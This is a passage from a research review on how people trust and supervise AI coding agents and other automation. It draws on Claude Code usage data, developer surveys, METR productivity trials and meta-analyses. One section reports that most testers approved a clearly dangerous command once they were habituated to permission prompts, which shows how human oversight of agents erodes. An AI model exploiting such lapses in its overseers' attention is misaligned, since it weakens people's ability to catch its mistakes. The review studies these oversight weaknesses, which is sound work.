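The rise from 5% to 9% in interruptions per turn may also be weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems, because experienced users may get more work out of each turn. In Anthropic's study of expertise, one instruction led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If those figures applied to new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, since expertise in a task is not the same as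 the number of sessions completed, but it shows that interruptions per turn can nearly double while interruptions per action fall.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Supervisors whose trust matched the agent's ability would step in less as it improved, but so would supervisors who had grown complacent while the agent happened to improve.

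The agent can also prompt supervision by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Developers may therefore start to treat the absence of a question as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is reliance in the narrow sense used for alarms. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agent makes a mistake without asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

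### Who is left after 750 sessions

Anthropic describes the gradual increase in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. But people who dislike an agent tend to stop using it, which could produce the same increase even if no individual user's trust changed.

The rise in automatic approval that Anthropic found could occur without any user changing their behavior, if those who don't approve automatically are more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 approve everything automatically from the first day while the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 quit and nobody else does, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, which is roughly the change Anthropic found. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their early sessions to their later ones and report separately on those who left.

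Settings also matter because Claude Code originally required manual approval by default. Some users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start but taken a while to find the option.

### Approval out of habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern harmless, routine commands, so a user who read each one carefully might also approve nearly all of them. The higher rejection rate for plans fits the finding that developers keep most of the decisions about what to do. Users can also reject a plan because they want a different approach, even if they don't doubt the agent's ability.

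To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

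This is much better evidence than the 97%, because the researchers knew which action was wrong. It shows how people can keep approving actions after they stop paying attention. However, the decline during a session may have another cause if testers who clicked without reading also got through more prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and developers protecting their own code might catch more.

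Anthropic published these figures to explain why, from 14 August 2026, it was making an automated check the default in place of manual approval on most of its individual and team plans. Comparing approval before and after that date would mostly measure the effect of the new default, because developers previously had to choose to work with fewer prompts and would afterwards get fewer without choosing.

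### What developers say about trust

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it, yet about 79% used the tools at least occasionally. These figures imply that at least about a quarter of respondents used AI tools while distrusting their accuracy.

| 2025 | Learning to code | 1–5 years' work | 5–10 years' work | Over 10 years' work |
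|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's accuracy | 37% | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| Distrust it | 44% | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| Use AI tools daily | 40% | 56% | 53% | 47% |

Among employed developers, trust and daily use both fall with experience, though trust falls by only three points. People learning to code have the highest trust but the lowest daily use. They may write code on fewer days, or their teachers may discourage AI. Either way, a group's average trust is a poor predictor of how often its members use the tools.

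The share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), while trust fell. In the 2025 data, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to a Stack Overflow article on AI trends (2026). Frequent use may build trust, but people who already trust a tool have more reason to use it every day.

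Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that increase may come from a change in the question, which had respondents choose between degrees of trust and distrust in 2025 but between descriptions of when they trusted AI in 2026.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
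| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who always checks AI's code could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the top answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2026 answer hardly describes trust in Lee and See's sense, since a person who can easily check the output isn't very vulnerable to its mistakes. We can't tell from these two questions whether the real change in trust was large or small.

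The respondents were also not a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. But results were similar in a separate community, blockchain developers. In Solidity's 2025 developer survey, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. Stack Overflow's 2026 respondents came from 169 countries, but the survey's main results don't give trust by country, so they don't add to the comparison of Americans, Taiwanese and Turks.

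Programming experience may affect how much people trust AI relative to themselves more than it affects how they check its code. Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code, each about one task. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. Yet the two groups' checking methods varied little, which would be unexpected if supervision depended on trust minus self-confidence. More than half of the accounts mentioned running the code, while automated tests and review by another person were rare. Running a program reveals a crash, but often doesn't reveal a wrong formula that produces a plausible number.

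### Expected, believed and measured speed

METR's 2025 trial tested whether developers' beliefs about AI match its effect on their work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, Fortune reported. The table compares their beliefs with the measured result and with the results of METR's second study, which began in August 2025. A minus sign means that AI saved time.

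| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, early 2025 | −24% | |
| Believed afterwards, early 2025 | About −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured later, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured later, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, and months of experience barely changed their minds. They were wrong by more than 20 points even at the favourable end of the interval. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so never sees how long the other way would have taken. The people who judged skin lesions in Ventura and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem because they never saw the correct diagnoses.

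Believing that AI saves time isn't the same as trusting it, and the belief is about how the developer and the tool perform together. Still, a developer might reasonably decide to use AI because of that belief, which was wrong here, as the work took longer with AI.

The 19% slowdown is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025. In the second study, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speedup, though the interval around the new estimate includes zero. A developer who had avoided AI since reading about the first trial might by then have been trusting it too little.

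METR considers even the newer figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back certain tasks. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 14%. The Claude Code data leaves out people who distrust the agent, whereas this experiment left out the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimates.

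Nobody can tell whether developers' beliefs have become more accurate without a reliable measure of how much time AI saves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that don't matter much, such as building a dashboard.

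METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that their answers were more realistic because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. But it also considers that they may have given the old result too much weight, which is a real danger when the tool keeps improving.

Researchers can use records of actual work to estimate time savings without asking people. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. But the estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give the agent, probably including some that nobody would have done by hand.

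### Companies as the source of the data

Only the company that runs a coding agent can see how hundreds of thousands of people supervise it, and that company has an interest in the results. Anthropic ends its study of autonomy by advising against rules that would make people approve every action, and the tests with paid professionals support a feature Anthropic sells. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis or find out which other results Anthropic left unpublished.

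Claude classified much of the data, which adds another uncertainty. In the study of expertise, it rated both the user's expertise and whether the session succeeded from the same transcript. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons might therefore have made its user look more expert.

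In 2026, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block inconvenient findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a different project, about the pace of research inside the company. For that project, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

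The teams in the usage studies relied on Claude to sort the conversations into categories, and saw only the totals. Some questions that had worked well on public conversations produced misleading categories on the real data. Privacy rules kept everyone from reading the conversations, so these errors were hard to catch. A question about whether a developer had really checked the agent's code would be especially prone to such errors, because the transcript may not show whether the developer read a file carefully or not at all.

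## Pooled evidence on the machine, the person and the setting

No single experiment covers enough machines and kinds of people to show what affects trust in general, so researchers use meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Several have compared the influence of the machine, the person and the setting, and researchers still cite the ranking from a 2011 meta-analysis. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites it as evidence that reliability and other system features predict trust better than human or environmental factors do.

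### What the meta-analyses found

That ranking comes from Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They found 29 studies of trust in robots. Of these, 10 had usable correlations (1,228 people) and 11 had usable comparisons between conditions or groups (1,567 people). *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to automation of all kinds.

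| | Robots (Hancock and colleagues) | Automation (Schaefer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with correlations | 10 | 16 |
| Machine | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Person | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Setting | 0.11 | Too few studies |
| Studies with comparisons | 11 | 30 |
| Machine | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Person | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| Setting | 0.47 | Too few studies |

The comparisons are in standard deviations, so they look larger than the correlations. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations.

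Among the machine factors, Hancock and colleagues separated performance, such as reliability and false alarms, from attributes, such as a robot's personality or how close it is. Performance correlated with trust at 0.34, and attributes at only 0.03. But how much more strongly trust is related to machine factors than to person factors depends on the type of study. In the comparisons that Schaefer and colleagues pooled, the two sets of factors have almost equal effects.

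Later meta-analyses give the person a larger role. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports that a 2021 update by Hancock's group found human factors significantly related to trust in robots. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context predicted trust. It excluded vulnerable groups, such as medical patients and people under 18. Presenting the results in *Trust in AI* (2021), Hancock called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare".

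The most detailed recent figures are in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025). Yu combined 592 effect sizes from 104 articles published up to April 2023, so the data include little research on generative AI. The participants came from many countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust in AI |
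|---|---|
| Attitude to technology | 0.65 |
| Social influence (whether people who matter to the user favour using AI) | 0.57 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 |
| Transparency | 0.26 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.25 |
| The AI's performance | 0.24 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 |
| Task risk | 0.03 |
| Age | −0.01 |

Attitude to technology has the strongest correlation with trust, well ahead of performance, but the estimate is rough. Yu's range for the correlation across settings is 0.18 to 1.11, although no correlation can exceed 1. Trust questionnaires also measure something close to attitude to technology, so some correlation is to be expected.

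These averages measure how much people trust a machine, which may differ from how much they should. Yu found a few studies relating trust in AI to task performance. In them, people who trusted the AI more did worse (−0.38), apparently because they followed wrong advice. Hancock warned that a model of what raises trust could help someone raise trust in a malevolent system.

### How to read a small average

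The −0.02 for human factors in the robot studies comes from two experiments, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. Their simple average is −0.44. The pooled figure would be −0.02 only if the second experiment had about 3% of the weight, or about seven of the 202 participants. That seems unlikely, so the published figure may be a mistake. Either way, Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that human characteristics don't matter, because so few studies had examined them.

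Even with many studies, an average effect near zero has several possible explanations. The characteristic may make little difference. The participants may have been too alike for its effect to show, as when a researcher looks for an effect of age among students who are all about 20. Or the characteristic may have opposite effects in different groups that cancel out.

In this invented example, researchers correlate trust with years of using similar systems among 600 students and 400 professionals.

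| | Students | Professionals | Everyone, weighted by numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience matters little | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Experience matters in opposite directions | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.08 |

The pooled figure is the same in both rows, and close to the 0.09 that Hancock and colleagues found for human factors. If the researchers had recruited 400 students and 600 professionals, the second row would have averaged −0.08, even though nobody would have reacted differently. Only the spread of results between groups shows that opposite effects are cancelling out in the average.

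Age may be a real case of opposite effects cancelling out in an average. Yu's average correlation for age, −0.01, combines +0.15 for chatbots and other AI with an identity of its own and −0.06 for algorithms without one. The effects seem to cancel across types of machine rather than groups of people, and the +0.15 estimate is uncertain.

Effects can also cancel out when a meta-analysis puts different characteristics in one category. Earlier studies that Chung and Yang review linked extraversion to more trust, and neuroticism and self-confidence to less trust. Averaging all three as "human factors" could give a figure near zero even if each one affected trust.

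The size of a machine effect depends partly on how different the researchers make the machines. Suppose people's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by half a point for every percentage point of reliability, and the standard deviation is 20. Comparing aids that are 60% and 80% reliable would give an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Comparing aids that are 40% and 100% reliable would give an effect of 1.5, even though people are just as sensitive to reliability. Researchers can choose how much the machines differ but usually not how much people differ, so comparing machine effects directly with person effects is risky.

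### Three patterns of trust over time

Chung and Yang studied how trust changes in different people doing the same task. They recruited 130 people with an average age of 22.6. Each completed 100 ten-second trials, steering a drifting circle with a joystick while drones sent photographs that might contain a threat. An automated detector gave a danger signal or an all-clear, and participants could accept it or switch screens to check the photographs themselves. They rated their trust after every trial. The detector was 62% to 70% reliable, depending on the participant.

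The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's ratings:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success by the detector adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, trust is 0.60, and a failure that adds 2 to β lowers it to 0.50. If α and β had already grown to 60 and 40, the same failure would lower trust only to 0.59, because each new event matters less as experience builds up.

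Chung and Yang then grouped participants by their average trust and by how well the model predicted their ratings.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 (70%) | 25 (19%) | 14 (11%) |
| Pattern | Higher trust, well predicted | Low trust, well predicted | Large swings, badly predicted |
| Trust after the task, out of 5 | 3.18 | 2.26 | 2.88 |
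| Trials in which they checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Total score, out of 1,500 | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The name "Bayesian decision makers" is a little misleading, because the model also fitted the disbelievers well. The disbelievers differed from the other group mainly in how much they trusted the detector. Their extra checking lowered their steering scores and didn't significantly improve their detection of threats. They were also more confident in their own performance, as the account based on trust minus self-confidence would predict.

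Two earlier studies had found the same three patterns. However, the grouping method always sorts people into groups, even if they lie along a continuum.

Before the task, participants answered questions on 12 personal characteristics, divided into 28 measures. Seven measures, from five of the characteristics, differed significantly between the groups.

| Characteristic | Measures that differed | Main difference |
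|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Masculinity (belief in traditional gender roles) | Highest in oscillators |
| Mood | Positive feelings | Highest in oscillators |
| Personality | Extraversion, intellect, neuroticism | Oscillators highest on the first two, disbelievers on neuroticism |
| Expectations of autonomous systems | Expected usefulness at work | Lowest in disbelievers |
| Beliefs about perfect automation | Expecting near-perfect performance | Lowest in disbelievers |

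Propensity to trust, the dispositional part of Hoff and Bashir's three-layer model, did not differ significantly. As with the signallers' questionnaire, there were more significant differences than expected by chance, but none would remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

Chung and Yang also used the seven measures to predict which group each person belonged to, and were right 70% of the time. They would have been right just as often if they had guessed "Bayesian decision maker" for all 130 participants.

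### Variation within a group and between groups

Two populations can differ in average trust because they contain different proportions of each type of person, even if each type reacts the same way in both. Average trust after the task was 2.97 across all 130 participants. It would be 2.79 in a population with 20 percentage points more disbelievers and 20 points fewer Bayesian decision makers. Training everyone would be a poor response to that gap if most people already trusted the system appropriately.

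An average difference between populations also predicts little about individuals when trust varies a lot within each population. The standard deviation of trust among Chung and Yang's participants was about 0.68. If two populations each had that standard deviation and their averages differed by 0.3 points, a random person from the less trusting population would trust the system more than a random person from the other about 38% of the time.

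Small samples make comparisons harder still. The fighter-pilot study had 13 participants. If 19% of a population are disbelievers, a random sample of that size will contain none about 6% of the time and five or more about 9% of the time. Two samples from the same profession could therefore give quite different averages. Researchers comparing students with pilots need to know how much either group's average would change with different recruits, and should publish the spread of trust in each group along with the average.

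### Does performance matter most everywhere?

This literature can be read as showing that a system's performance matters most to trust in every group. Both older meta-analyses found strong correlations between machine factors and trust, and in his 2021 presentation Hancock still called reliability critical. In the drone experiment, reliability had an effect size of 0.77 on agreement with alerts and country only 0.003, though the calculation inflated the reliability figure. Hancock and colleagues also describe a bomb-disposal unit that promoted its robot for good work, while soldiers in Iraq never used an armed robot in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. These are only anecdotes, but they fit this reading because both groups were soldiers and the robots' performance differed.

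An effect that is strong on average can still be absent in some groups. In Pak and colleagues' study, reliability seemed to affect trust in the pooled data, but the whole effect came from the students.

A competing explanation is that results depend on the domain and the users. The study of cadets and older adults is the most direct evidence for this, despite doubts about how it labelled its stories. The meta-analyses also support it, because the results they pool vary so much. Across the five studies that Hancock and colleagues used to correlate performance with trust, chance differences between samples explained only 3% of the variation in results. Yu estimates that 80% of the true correlations between AI performance and trust lie between −0.09 and 0.56. If these are normally distributed, the correlation is zero or negative in about one setting in six.

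The type of task may explain some of this variation. It seems to explain the conflicting preferences for AI and for humans in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis that MIT Sloan summarised. But much of the variation may come from research methods. Yu found an average correlation between performance and trust of 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments. It was 0.40 in studies done in person and 0.21 in those done online. Yu tested whether results depended on the type of AI, the measure of trust, the study design and the setting, but did not test the effect of participants' occupation or nationality. The pooled evidence therefore shows that the effect of performance varies, but it does not show that differences between users are the reason.

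The two readings may also be partly compatible. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) argues that a system's performance affects trust through the operator's perception of it. Performance could then matter to everyone, while groups differ in how well they notice it. Yu's correlation with trust is 0.70 for perceived ability and 0.24 for performance. The gap fits this idea, although people who say a system is capable may be expressing their trust in it.

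### An experiment that could decide

To separate the effects of domain and user group, researchers could give pilots, radiologists and students the same two tasks, one with aircraft and one with medical scans, both simple enough for a student to learn. They would randomly set the automated aid's accuracy at 60%, 75% or 90%, and tell half the participants what it was. Everyone would rate their trust after each trial on a scale that works the same way in all three groups.

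| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Reliability raises trust about equally in every group and task | Performance matters everywhere |
| The effect differs between tasks, but in the same way for every group | Results depend on the domain |
| The effect differs between groups in both tasks | Results depend on the users |
| The effect is largest for professionals in their own field | Results depend on the match between user and domain |
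| The groups differ only when they don't know the aid's accuracy | Groups differ in how well they perceive performance |

The experiment would have to be large. If each person used only one version of the aid, researchers would need about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting a reliability effect of half a standard deviation. They would need about 2,000 to detect a difference between two groups if the effect was half a standard deviation in one and a quarter in the other. Having each person use several versions would reduce that number, but few studies of pilots or soldiers have had nearly that many participants.
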